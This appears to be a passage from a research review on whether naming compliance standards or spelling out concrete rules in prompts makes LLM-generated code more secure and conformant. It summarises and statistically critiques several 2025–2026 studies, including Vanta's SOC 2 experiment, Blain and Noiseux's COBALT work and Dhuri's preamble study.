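Repeated generations help more when generation noise is large relative to the differences between tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this is usually the case when comparing two models on the same questions. For a typical pair of models on a 164-problem coding test, the difference needed for significance was 11 points without pairing or repeats, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with both. This pattern may not hold for prompts that name a standard. Naming SOC 2 could matter a great deal for an upload handler and hardly at all for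 a date function, which would raise ρ and make extra tasks more useful.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine full runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those numbers account only for generation noise on a fixed set of 500 tasks, so more runs wouldn't establish that the improvement extends to other tasks.

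The safest simple analysis is to average the repeats within each task, including any paraphrases of it, and treat each task's average difference as one observation. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question in his two main test sets and counted the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. Deaconu and colleagues ran each prompt several times and produced more than 123,000 programs on one benchmark, but the precision of their averages also depends on how many separate problems those programs address.

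### Many comparisons and several models

A researcher who tests 15 controls separately at the 5% level has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if the prompt affects none of them and the tests are independent. *Holm's procedure* limits that chance to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

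Dhuri applied Holm's procedure to his five models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest p-value, 0.021, so the procedure reached it last and compared it with a threshold of 0.05. If all five models had produced 0.021, none would have passed, because the first threshold would have been 0.05/5 = 0.01.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It suits a first search through many controls, when the researcher plans to confirm the promising ones on new code. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, so a user cannot correct only for the few they want to report.

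Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. With 15 controls, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the first step of the correction takes about 700 generations per arm instead of 390. The prompt may still affect a control whose difference is not significant after correction, so the report should include the confidence interval along with the verdict.

Pooling models, like pooling repeats, can make results look more precise than they are. Dhuri's five models produced 250 pairs, of which 100 differed, 95 of them in favour of the preamble. A sign test on those 100 would give a p-value of around 10⁻²², but the models all worked on the same 50 tasks. Dhuri ruled out that test in advance as *pseudoreplication*, which means counting related observations as independent, and reported the pooled figures only as a description.

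A researcher can estimate the average effect for these particular models by averaging across them within each task and analysing the 50 results. A claim about models in general would need a larger sample of models. If each model counts as one observation, p is 0.0625 even when all five models show an effect in the same direction.

### Checking a null result

A finding of no difference is worth attributing to the model's behaviour only after the researcher has ruled out problems with the experiment. Five checks cover the common problems.

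1. **Ceiling.** Look at the neutral score for each control. GPT-5.6 Sol's code had 12 defects across Dhuri's 50 tasks without the preamble, so at least 38 tasks had no recorded defect to remove. A useful test needs controls that neutral code often omits.

2. **Blind instrument.** Give the scorer programs with known differences. Dhuri wrote a weak and a strong solution for every task and confirmed that his checkers could tell them apart. He also used the security scanner Bandit, which has no rule for a payment handler that charges a customer twice when a request is repeated. A study that relied on Bandit alone would report no change in that defect even if the prompt eliminated it.

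3. **Too few tasks.** Report the confidence interval and the number of separate tasks, and check whether the interval fits inside a margin chosen in advance. Hundreds of repeats on three tasks don't make up for having only three tasks.

4. **Averaging of opposite effects.** Suppose the SOC 2 sentence raises the share of handlers with an access check from 40% to 60% and lowers the share with a file-size limit from 60% to 40%. The average stays at 50%. Results for each control, task and model would reveal the two changes. An average can also dilute a change that affects only a few measures: in Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour didn't move, although two of them shifted clearly.

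5. **A context the model never received.** Save the exact input sent to the model, including any instruction files the agent opened. Then put an instruction with an obvious result in the same place, such as "Begin every file with the comment HERON", and run a few extra generations. If the comment doesn't appear, the SOC 2 sentence may not be reaching the model either.

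## Does one sentence about compliance change the code?

The results of two studies from 2026 appear to conflict. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, adding one sentence that mentioned SOC 2 roughly doubled conformance in code from two older Claude models on two of four tasks. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux told models to follow security best practices, and the share of flawed programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The studies used different models, tasks, wordings and definitions of failure, any of which could explain the gap.

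### The SOC 2 experiment

Vanta's researchers chose four tasks whose controls are visible in source code:

- a command-line tool that puts files into Amazon's S3 storage service;
- a login service in Python;
- a Terraform configuration for an Amazon database;
- an upload handler that stores a document with the user's name and email.

Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 each did every task twice, once from the neutral text and once from the same text with the extra sentence at the end, for a total of 24 programs. The table shows the percentage of rubric items that each program satisfied, first without the sentence and then with it.

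| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mean gain, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tool | 47 → 87 | 47 → 93 | 50 → 100 | 43 points |
| Upload handler | 50 → 92 | 50 → 100 | 75 → 100 | 46 points |
| Database | 77 → 100 | 77 → 100 | 88 → 100 | 23 points |
| Login service | 86 → 86 | 79 → 86 | 86 → 89 | 4 points |

The averages leave out Opus 5 because the researchers added it 20 days later, under slightly different conditions.

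The paper's summary claims that the sentence brought conformance to 86–100% in every case and was "worth 23 to 50 points". The 86–100% range matches the table, but only eight of the twelve pairs gained 23 to 50 points. The login services gained 0, 7 and 3 points, and Opus 5's database configuration gained 12. Elsewhere the paper states that the sentence raised conformance in all eight pairs from the two older models, but Fable 5's login service didn't change. The average gain over all twelve pairs is about 27 points.

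The storage figure is also too high because it doesn't credit the older models' neutral tools with Amazon's default protections. Including those protections cuts the older models' average gain from 43 points to about 30.

### What the sentence added and what it left out

When the prompt included the SOC 2 sentence, the storage tools explicitly blocked public access, kept earlier versions of files, refused unencrypted connections and logged who opened each file. The older models' database configurations gained three settings that their neutral versions lacked: a customer-controlled encryption key, mandatory encrypted connections, and login through Amazon's identity service. The upload handlers encrypted stored files, checked each file's actual content, required a separate access token for each document and provided a way to delete documents.

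One improvement didn't show up in the scores. The neutral database configurations from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both left the master password readable in Terraform's records. With the compliance sentence, both models used a setting that has Amazon create the password, so Terraform never receives it. The rubric checked only for a hardcoded password, so both models' configurations passed with or without the sentence.

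Code could also get a perfect score and still have a security problem. Opus 4.8's upload handler scored 100% with the sentence but specified a version of the python-multipart library that has a published vulnerability. Its neutral handler specified the same version.

The compliance sentence had the least effect on the login service. Neither older model included a hook for multi-factor authentication, which is a place in the code to add a second proof of identity, such as a phone code. Both also failed an item on cookie settings, but that hardly matters because their services used tokens and set no cookies.

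None of the six login services offered a way to remove or disable an account, even though one of SOC 2's criteria covers credentials that are no longer valid. The older models don't seem to have lost points for this. Their final score of 86% is 12 items out of 14, and the two they missed were the multi-factor and cookie items. If the rubric had included a separate item for account removal, they would have scored 12 out of 15, or 80%.

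The researchers think the compliance sentence works best on options that belong to what the model is already writing. A Terraform description of a database has named slots for encryption and connection settings, whereas a request for a login endpoint has no obvious slot for multi-factor authentication. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the results of four tasks, so it still needs its own test.

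The compliance sentence had no room to improve two of the controls. None of the six upload handlers wrote a user's email address to its log, though the researchers had put roughly even odds on at least one doing so. None let a crafted filename reach outside the storage folder.

### How much weight the SOC 2 result can bear

Each score comes from a single program, so some of the gains could be luck. Suppose each of six rubric items appears at random in half of the programs. The scores of two programs from the same prompt would then differ by three or more, the size of the older models' database gains, about 15% of the time. They would differ by five or more, as the scores of each older model's two upload handlers did, only 0.6% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the storage and upload results. It is also not a very good explanation for the database gains, since both models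 added the same three settings.

The evidence about dangerous code is weaker. The paper reports that the sentence removed every insecure construction, and the most serious ones were in upload handlers. Two of the three neutral handlers let anyone download any document, while none of the three written with the sentence did. If the sentence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 40% of the time.

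Four tasks are also too few to support a claim about backend code in general. The average score rose on all four, but if each task counts as one observation, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125.

The sentence also declared the data sensitive, so much of the upload gain could have occurred even without a named standard. Access logs and key rotation look more like a response to an audit, but the experiment had no prompt that could confirm this.

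The researchers also used only one wording and one company's models. They have committed to generating three programs for each combination, and they say their first extension would be to test other companies' models.

Vanta has a commercial interest in the controls that the compliance sentence doesn't produce. It publishes a rule file for coding agents, generated from an organisation's SOC 2 controls, and offers a Claude plugin that Anthropic describes as writing fixes to a customer's infrastructure code. The finding that developers must name the remaining controls one by one makes the rule file look useful, although the finding that a sentence anyone can add for free supplies most of the missing controls does little for sales. Vanta has registered a test of the rule file but hasn't run it.

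### A security instruction that barely helped

Looking for a different kind of failure, Blain and Noiseux gave each of seven models 500 programming tasks, 100 in each of five categories. They checked the resulting 3,500 programs with their own verifier, COBALT, which looks for suspicious patterns and, where possible, uses a solver to find an input that triggers the fault. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs overall, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

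| Category | Programs with a flaw |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling (database queries, file paths, shell commands) | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

The solver confirmed 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 flagged programs, and the rest only matched a pattern. In the overflow checks, the number of items can take any value, so a confirmation shows that some value breaks the calculation but not that an attacker could supply it in a finished product. Blain and Noiseux therefore built attacks for seven of the findings, and six worked. Their abstract describes all six as crashes, but one was a cracked password hash and another was an SQL injection.

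The test of security instructions was much smaller, with five models and an earlier set of 50 tasks. A system message told each model to apply security best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce production-ready code. The message named no law, standard or audit, so it tests a general request for security, not regulatory framing. The instruction about overflow is also a fairly specific rule.

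| Model | Flawed programs, no security instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| Mean | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The smaller set of tasks had a higher rate of flaws from the start, so its 60.8%, compared with 55.8% in the main study, doesn't mean the instruction made the code worse.

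The instruction reduced the number of flawed programs from 162 to 152 out of 250. If the 250 results in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 12.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5. Blain and Noiseux dismiss the improvement as noise and conclude that security instructions are not a meaningful safeguard. Their data fit that conclusion, but also fit a moderately useful effect that 50 tasks were too few to detect.

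Authentication and cryptography improved modestly. Memory allocation hardly changed in any model, even though overflow was the one fault the instruction named. Scoring errors may have contributed, since a verifier that looks for a missing guard could overlook a guard in an unusual place, but they would not easily explain an effect near zero across all five models.

Ignorance doesn't fully explain it either, because the same models recognised most of their own proven flaws when asked to review their code. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own and GPT-4o caught 12 of 18. The paper contrasts the overall 79% detection rate with the 55.8% rate of writing flawed code. Subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap between finding and avoiding flaws, because the 79% is a share of flawed programs, while the 55.8% is a share of all programs from a different set of tasks.

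Blain and Noiseux also compared COBALT with six other tools. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 19 of the 250 programs in the smaller set, or 7.6%, though the abstract attributes this figure to all six tools. Three C analysers together flagged only 4 of 87 C programs. CodeQL, which traces how data moves through a program, found none of the 90 programs with a proven flaw. Semgrep flagged two of those 90, but for a risky text function in the same code rather than for the proven flaw.

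The comparison shows that the other tools miss flaws COBALT finds, but it can't show which flaws COBALT misses, because the list of flaws came from COBALT. Blain and Noiseux, who founded Cobalt AI, conclude that only formal verification can establish whether such flaws are exploitable, which favours their own technology.

### Missing settings and faulty arithmetic

Most of the controls that appeared in Vanta's programs can be added without changing the rest of the code. For example, adding access logging to a storage tool takes one more call to Amazon's service. The names of these controls, such as "encryption at rest" and "access logging", also often appear alongside SOC 2 in compliance documents, so a model can associate them with the standard's name.

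An overflow is part of the working code. To prevent one, the model has to compare the number of items with a safe maximum before each multiplication. SOC 2's criteria don't mention integer arithmetic, so "This service is subject to SOC 2" gives no hint that the multiplication matters. The sentence would probably do little for the memory tasks, but neither team tested its wording on the other's tasks.

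The studies also scored programs differently. Vanta measured the share of controls present, while Blain and Noiseux counted a program as flawed if it had even one flaw, so a program that went from three flaws to one would still count as flawed. Vanta's results still show a difference under the stricter method. If any missing control makes a program a failure, all twelve neutral programs fail, compared with six of the twelve written with the SOC 2 sentence. The choice of score therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, although the stricter method would not register the small gains in the login services.

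Model age may matter more. Vanta tested flagship models from 2026, whereas the security-instruction test included a Claude model from October 2024. On the one subject both studies cover closely, the newer models did much better without being asked for security. All of Vanta's neutral login services hashed passwords properly, while COBALT flagged 44% of authentication programs, many of which involved passwords. In Patir and colleagues' study, asking for security likewise helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini far more than Qwen2.5-14B.

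Even so, capable models don't reliably write secure code on request. *SecureForge* (Liu, Einstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models still fall short when the prompt asks for secure production code and lists the relevant weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* describes a similar result from the security company Backslash, which tested seven versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. However, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* cites work by Bruni and colleagues in which a security-focused opening to the prompt substantially reduced vulnerabilities. Since results vary, the 4-point figure shouldn't be treated as the general effect of asking for security.

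An experiment could settle much of this by giving the same current models both sets of tasks with the SOC 2 sentence, the general security instruction or a placebo added. If the SOC 2 sentence improved results on the storage tool but not on the memory tasks, and the security instruction did the same, the kind of failure would be the main explanation. If the SOC 2 sentence clearly outperformed the security instruction on the storage tool, the wording would matter as well.

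### Other standards by name

A few experiments have named other standards, though most lack the neutral prompt that would make them comparable.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that computes checksums, short values used to detect whether data has changed in transit. The prompt specified that the code be "100% compliant" with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for safety-critical systems such as aircraft and cars. A commercial checker found between 13 and 67 violations in programs of 52 to 69 lines, so naming the standard didn't secure full compliance. But Umer didn't request the same code without mentioning MISRA, so we can't tell whether naming it reduced the number of violations.

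The counts are also only a rough guide to quality. DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but didn't compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data, where the checker flagged eight numbers, four of them twice. When Umer pasted one faulty function back with the rule it broke, ChatGPT corrected it.

*Evaluating the Efficiency of LLM Generated Software* does include a neutral prompt, alongside one that emphasised security and included best practices from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security. With the security prompt, GPT-4's code had 33.3% fewer critical flaws and 53.8% fewer high-severity ones, but Llama 4's had 10–15% more flaws across the critical, high and medium levels. DeepSeek's high-severity flaws didn't change, and its low-severity flaws rose by 40%. These are relative changes and may come from small counts: a fall from three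 flaws to two is 33.3%, and a fall from 13 to six is 53.8%. Still, the opposite results for GPT-4 and Llama 4 are a reason not to assume that Vanta's result on three Claude models holds for other models.

Web accessibility is a closer parallel to regulatory framing. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) explain how to make websites usable for people with disabilities, and developers use them to meet laws such as the European Accessibility Act. In *Human or LLM?*, Suh and Malek (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rebuild interface files from ten real web projects. One prompt didn't mention accessibility, and another told the model to consider accessibility guidelines. The instruction and two more elaborate prompting methods brought only limited gains. General instructions often led the models to add accessibility attributes where they didn't belong, which created new faults.

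*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 working as coding agents. None of the 90 websites the agents built from neutral prompts was fully accessible, and all 90 had text or other elements with too little colour contrast. The team then repeated 24 of the configurations with a "Skill", a file of detailed guidance that an agent can load when it seems relevant. A general accessibility Skill raised the average score from 88.1 to 92.1. A second Skill, with scripts for checking contrast, cut the share of elements with contrast faults from 12.5% to 4.0%.

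A Skill contains much more than a standard's name, so these results aren't evidence about the effect of a single sentence. But with the general Skill, the websites' scores for doing what the prompt requested fell by an average of 19 points. Vanta couldn't have detected a drop like this because it never ran its programs. A storage tool that gained every SOC 2 control but stopped uploading files would still have scored 100%.

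Most of the evidence on privacy laws and the EU AI Act concerns output other than code. Dhuri's preamble names HIPAA in coding prompts, but it also states the rules. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) gives chatbots requests that would breach privacy law if granted, then repeats them with a system message requiring strict adherence to HIPAA and GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is close to naming a standard in a coding prompt, but the test measures whether a chatbot reveals health information, which is a poor guide to whether it would add access logging to code.

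The extra guidance in *From Regulation to Implementation* made the most difference for data-protection impact assessments, which GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. These assessments often left out storage limits, people's rights over their data and the risk that remains after safeguards. For digital battery passports, the other type of document in the study, most models included the required content with or without extra guidance. The study attributes this difference to how much structure the rules provide. If code follows the same pattern, just naming GDPR would improve the upload handler less than naming a standard that lists concrete technical controls, such as PCI DSS.

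## Does stating the rules work better than naming the standard?

A developer who knows what a standard requires can write the requirements into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them. In Dhuri's September 2026 study, checkers found 23 defects in 250 programs that five models wrote when a fixed preamble of rules came before the task, compared with 148 without the preamble. But the preamble also named two standards, so these totals don't show how much of the reduction came from the rules.

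### The preamble and the tasks

The preamble has four parts:

- a role, which makes the model a senior backend engineer at a firm where reviewers check code against PCI DSS and HIPAA;
- a context, which gives the Python version and five rules about money, dates, database queries, passwords for other services, and logs;
- an instruction to implement exactly what the task asks and nothing more;
- seven constraints, which repeat the money rule and cover repeated requests, password storage, redirects, file paths, invalid input and ambiguous requirements.

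Dhuri took the template from his own book, *Delta*, where he argues that generated code fails because developers leave much of what they know out of the prompt. He paid for the study himself, but the book gives him an interest in the result.

He wrote 50 tasks of the kind found in finance, healthcare and insurance, such as calculating a partial refund, recording a payment notification or checking a login. A refund task includes no instructions on how the program should represent money. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B each did every task once with the preamble and once without.

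Two of the defects he looked for are less familiar than a weak password hash. One is using binary floating-point numbers for money. They can't represent most decimal fractions exactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and a check that two partial refunds equal the total can fail. The other is a handler that isn't *idempotent*, which means that receiving a request twice has a different effect from receiving it once. Payment companies resend a notification when they get no reply, so such a handler may record one payment as two.

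Each task had one to five of the nine syntax-tree checkers assigned to it, and each checker could report at most one defect per program. That makes 106 possible defects per model for each version of the prompt.

### Results by model and by kind of task

| Model | Defects without preamble | Defects with preamble | Reduction | Tasks improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 9 | 80% | 24 / 2 |
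| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 6 | 85% | 21 / 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 | 2 | 93% | 24 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | 2 | 91% | 17 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 4 | 67% | 9 / 1 |
| Total | 148 | 23 | 84% | 95 / 5 |

The other 150 of the 250 pairs had equal numbers of defects, but the improvement was still statistically significant for every model.

Dhuri observes that the preamble removed the most defects from the models that started with the most. This is largely because those models had more defects to remove. Gemini started with 44, and GPT-5.6 Sol with only 12. The percentage reductions do not follow this order. His description of the preamble as a floor fits the data better, because the models' totals ranged from 12 to 44 without it and from 2 to 9 with it.

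The results differ more between kinds of task. The table below shows the number of defects per applicable check across all five models.

| Kind of task | Checks | Failed without preamble | Failed with preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 115 | 66 (57%) | 8 (7%) |
| Repeated requests | 65 | 32 (49%) | 2 (3%) |
| Dates, ten tasks | 50 | 31 (62%) | 5 (10%) |
| Dates, two tasks that depend on a time zone | 15 | 0 | 0 |
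| Login and access | 285 | 19 (7%) | 8 (3%) |

Login and access had the most checks but accounted for only 11 of the 125 defects removed. Models already hash passwords and protect database queries in most programs, which leaves little for a rule to improve. Dhuri suggests that the remaining defects, such as redirects to an address that an attacker supplies, may also be hard to prevent with a general rule.

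Only two date tasks, the billing cutoff and the nightly job, had no defects. The text of both tasks already mentioned time zones, so the preamble had nothing to add. The nightly job, for example, was due at 02:30 New York time. That time doesn't exist on the night the clocks go forward, so a correct solution has to handle time zones.

Dhuri also uses these two tasks to argue that the content of the rules matters, because a preamble that worked only by making models think longer should have helped here too. That doesn't follow, because the code for these tasks had no defects for any preamble to remove.

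### The independent scanner

Each checker tests for something the preamble forbids, so Dhuri also ran Bandit, a tool developed independently of his study. Bandit reported 53 issues of medium or high severity without the preamble and 11 with it, and the count fell for every model.

This is useful support, but for a different part of the result, because Bandit has no rules for money arithmetic or repeated requests, which account for 88 of the 125 defects that the preamble removed.

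The scanner evidence is also weaker for some models than for others. With the preamble, Claude Sonnet 5 had fewer Bandit issues on ten tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer on nine, and neither had more on any task. DeepSeek and Gemini each improved on eight tasks and got worse on two, while Qwen improved on seven and got worse on one. Sign tests for these three models give p-values of 0.07 to 0.11. One of Dhuri's registered questions was whether any hypothesis would fail a significance test in most of the models. He answers no, but cites only the checkers. His hypothesis about Bandit fails the sign test in three of the five models.

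He also reviewed a random 10% of the checkers' findings, 18 in all, and judged them all real defects. A sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. False alarms could explain the fall from 148 to 23 only if they were much more common without the preamble.

### What the preamble's success leaves open

The preamble combines a role, the names of two standards and a list of rules, and any of these could have changed the code. The names probably don't explain most of the gain, because neither PCI DSS nor HIPAA specifies how to round a refund or handle a duplicate payment notification, the two kinds of task that improved the most. For the names to explain those improvements, they would have to make the model more careful in general, and that care would have to improve its handling of decimals in particular.

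The role and the extra length are harder to rule out. Dhuri cites a study by Garg in which, on easy tasks, telling the model to reason first, with no specification in the prompt, reproduced much of the gain from writing one. A placebo preamble of 267 words would have tested this. The whole experiment cost less than $20 in model fees, so another 250 programs would probably have cost about $10. Dhuri plans to include a neutral preamble and a reason-first prompt in his next study.

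Dhuri didn't test whether the programs worked. A checker reports nothing when a program omits the part that would have contained the defect, so an incomplete refund function could count as an improvement. He did check afterwards whether the files compiled. Of the complete files, 247 of the 248 generated without the preamble compiled, as did all 236 generated with it. This rules out widespread syntax errors, but a program can compile and still refund the wrong amount.

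The scoring also can't measure specificity, because none of the nine checkers tests for good practice that the preamble doesn't mention. A preamble that improved the whole program would get the same score as one that improved only the listed items.

These limits matter more for explaining the effect than for using it. A team that adopts the same preamble for similar standalone Python tasks has good reason to expect fewer of the nine defects, but it doesn't know whether it could cut the role, the names or the rules without losing the benefit.

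### Legal text and checklists

A prompt can include a rule in several forms, and some help more than others. *From Regulation to Implementation* tested four levels of detail in prompts for GDPR data-protection assessments and digital battery passports. Five models produced each document 20 times at each level, for 800 outputs.

The least detailed prompts let the model decide what the document needed, which is close to naming a standard. The most detailed prompt for the assessment broke GDPR's four broad requirements into 21 items, such as how long the organisation keeps the data and what risk remains after safeguards. Consistency below measures how reliably the same fields appeared in repeated runs, averaged across the five models. A score of 1 means they appeared every time.

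| Added for the assessment | Consistency | Added for the passport | Passports that fit the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | Name of the relevant template section | 90% |
| The law's own wording | 0.64 | The regulation's text | 98% |
| A plain-language summary | 0.70 | Extraction rules and a list of mandatory data | 60% |
| A list of 21 required items | 0.82 | Annotated regulation, full template and extraction rules | 5% |

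Quoting GDPR made the assessments no more consistent than letting the model choose the sections. GDPR requires an assessment of risks, for example, but doesn't list the entries it should contain. The 21-item list specified those entries, and for most models it also produced the most complete assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Mistral model needed the list less, since they wrote highly complete assessments at every level of instruction.

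A developer who pastes a clause of HIPAA into a prompt may gain little over one who just writes "HIPAA". An instruction such as "Record the user, the time and the file whenever someone opens a patient's letter" gives the model something to implement.

Extra detail in the prompt added little content to the passports, and the share in the right technical format fell sharply. Common faults included properties that the format doesn't allow. The prompt levels weren't cumulative, and the most detailed prompt added several things at once, so the results don't show which addition caused the drop. Only 13 of the 400 passports at any level passed full validation.

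### Server settings with structured requirements

*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to ordinary programming. Ansible configures servers from text files, and a set of such files is called a *role*. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes lists of recommended settings for particular products, with steps for applying each one. The researchers first used a one-sentence request to ask 16 models for a role that installs Tomcat, a web server.

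All 16 results had security weaknesses, and none used Ansible's built-in encrypted storage for passwords. The researchers then asked each model whether its code followed any standards. The seven that named relevant standards had not written safer code. Their code averaged 0.599 on a security scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.618 for the six that answered that they had followed none.

The second prompt gave the exact settings, such as −1 for Tomcat's shutdown port, which disables the port, and the owner and permissions for the log folder. It covered 21 CIS controls in 1,696 words and marked each item as mandatory, recommended or forbidden. A shorter prompt did the same for seven controls on the MongoDB database.

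Only four of the 16 models produced valid code that the researchers judged to meet the constraints. The researchers ran each role and then scored the resulting server with CIS's assessment tool.

| Model | Tomcat controls passed | MongoDB controls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Pixtral Large | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 85.7% |

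The last two passed fewer than half of the Tomcat controls, so "met the constraints" overstates their results. Still, the best human-written roles in a public library passed 23.8% of the controls for Tomcat and 42.85% for MongoDB. The people who wrote those roles may not have been trying to satisfy CIS, so the comparison mostly shows that people rarely meet the CIS list without trying to.

Ten models had written Tomcat roles without syntax errors from the short request, so at least six of those failed once the prompt contained the full requirements. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest score of the group on a well-known test of software repair, returned incomplete code with syntax errors. Konala and colleagues attribute the failures to difficulty following many constraints at once. They also wrote the prompt in its own notation, asked for the bare minimum of code, and threatened regeneration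 if the model failed, any of which could have contributed.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each wrote one role per product, so a second attempt might have changed which four succeeded. Konala and colleagues report no CIS scores for the roles from the short request, so the gain in conformance is unknown. The four successful models did improve by 19–49% on a general quality score. Konala and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that said only "follow the CIS benchmark".

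### "Securely" and more specific instructions

In Liu, Pan and colleagues' *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2026), nine models wrote Chrome browser extensions for 140 purposes, with 12 attempts at each. The system message told them to make sure the extension worked "correctly and securely". Even so, each model wrote at least one vulnerable extension for between 18% and 50% of the purposes.

The share of all extensions with a flaw was much lower, at about 7% for GPT-4o (115 of 1,680 attempts) and about 16% for DeepSeek-R1 (277). Every prompt in the main experiment contained the word "securely", so the word wasn't enough to prevent flaws, but the experiment can't show whether it helped. In a side test limited to extensions that save images by dragging them, changing the system message and other parts of the prompt made no clear difference.

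Liu and colleagues then tried explicit requirements, such as checking where a message comes from and not sending data to outsiders. Their example is an extension that manages login cookies for the US patent office's website. The original version accepted messages from outside and returned the cookie to any sender. With explicit requirements, the extension listened only for messages from its own components, which closed that route. The paper gives only this example and no counts, so it supports the idea that concrete requirements can help but doesn't show how often they do.

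The same study also found that more detail does not always make code safer. When the researchers described how the original extensions worked and which browser functions they used, the vulnerability rate rose for most models, in some cases to 60% or higher. The originals came from a collection of extensions with known flaws, so the design that the extra detail specified was probably unsafe. The security requirements instead stated what the design had to prevent.

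### What stated rules can break

Rules can also stop a program from working. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five models write missing functions in 105 tasks from real Java projects. One version of the prompt added five secure-coding guidelines based on OWASP's standards and the weaknesses in the tasks. The guidelines often led to code that didn't compile, and they didn't reliably prevent vulnerabilities. Some models benefited and others got worse.

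A function in an existing project has to fit the code around it. One plausible cause of the failures is that a model told to clean all user input calls a cleaning function the project doesn't have. Dhuri's tasks asked for standalone files, where a model can supply whatever it needs, so his good compilation results may not carry over to a large codebase.

The baseline in RealSec-bench was also very low. Without the guidelines, the best model's code passed the functional tests in about 16% of tasks. Fewer than 6% of any model's first attempts both worked and were secure. The guidelines were broad principles, so the study is better evidence about general security advice than about exact requirements such as "store money as whole cents".

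A program can also pass a security check because it does nothing. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested four methods for making models write safer code, and scored security and function on the same programs. The methods often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. One task was to create files containing random numbers. The original program worked but let a crafted folder name reach outside the intended location. One of the methods left only the import lines and the function's name, which a scanner would pass.

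Two of the methods retrain the model, and a third adds security advice to the prompt and changes how the model selects each token. The fourth only rewrites the prompt. Most of the models were small or old. These results therefore don't show that a list of rules makes a model delete code.

Dai and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit. If p is the share of functional tests that a program passes, then

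score = (e^p − 1)/(e − 1) if the program is secure, and 0 otherwise.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses a partial-credit score as a secondary measure. A secure program gets 0.38 if it passes half its tests and 0.85 if it passes 90%, and an empty function that passes no tests gets 0. For its main result, the paper requires programs to pass every test. Requiring every test to pass suits a question about code that a team will deploy, while partial credit shows whether a failing program was nearly right.

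### When a rule conflicts with the task

A stated rule can be wrong for a particular program, and models may follow it anyway. Lunghi and colleagues call this *overcompliance*. They measured it in a method that used a scanner to check the code after each new line. If the scanner raised a warning, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. The prompt included an instruction to ignore any recommendation that conflicted with the task.

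Even so, when the scanner warned against the network setting that the web-server tasks required, the models nearly always removed it, and two of the three never kept it.

The models didn't follow every warning. Another rule flags programs that fetch a web address computed at run time, which many of the tasks required. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Models can disregard a rule that doesn't fit the task, but a developer can't rely on them to do so.

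The outcome also depended on how much of the program the rule affected. A model could usually satisfy a warning about reading XML files by switching to a safer library. DeepSeek's net gain on this warning, the share of cases where it solved the security problem minus the share where it broke the program, was 28 percentage points. A warning about running text as code usually requires a redesign. DeepSeek had a net gain of 64 points on that warning, while Qwen2.5-72B had a net loss of 33 because it often removed the dangerous part without building a working replacement.

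The same risk applies to a preamble, although the rates may not transfer from warnings that interrupt the model halfway through a file. A preamble that applies to every task will eventually be used for one it doesn't suit. Suppose it forbids logging email addresses, and a developer asks for a log of every address that a newsletter failed to reach. The model might leave out the addresses and produce a useless log. A bare mention of HIPAA is less likely to cause this failure because it doesn't prohibit anything so specific. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing conflicting warnings before the model receives them, which for a preamble means checking the rules against the task.

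### A direct comparison

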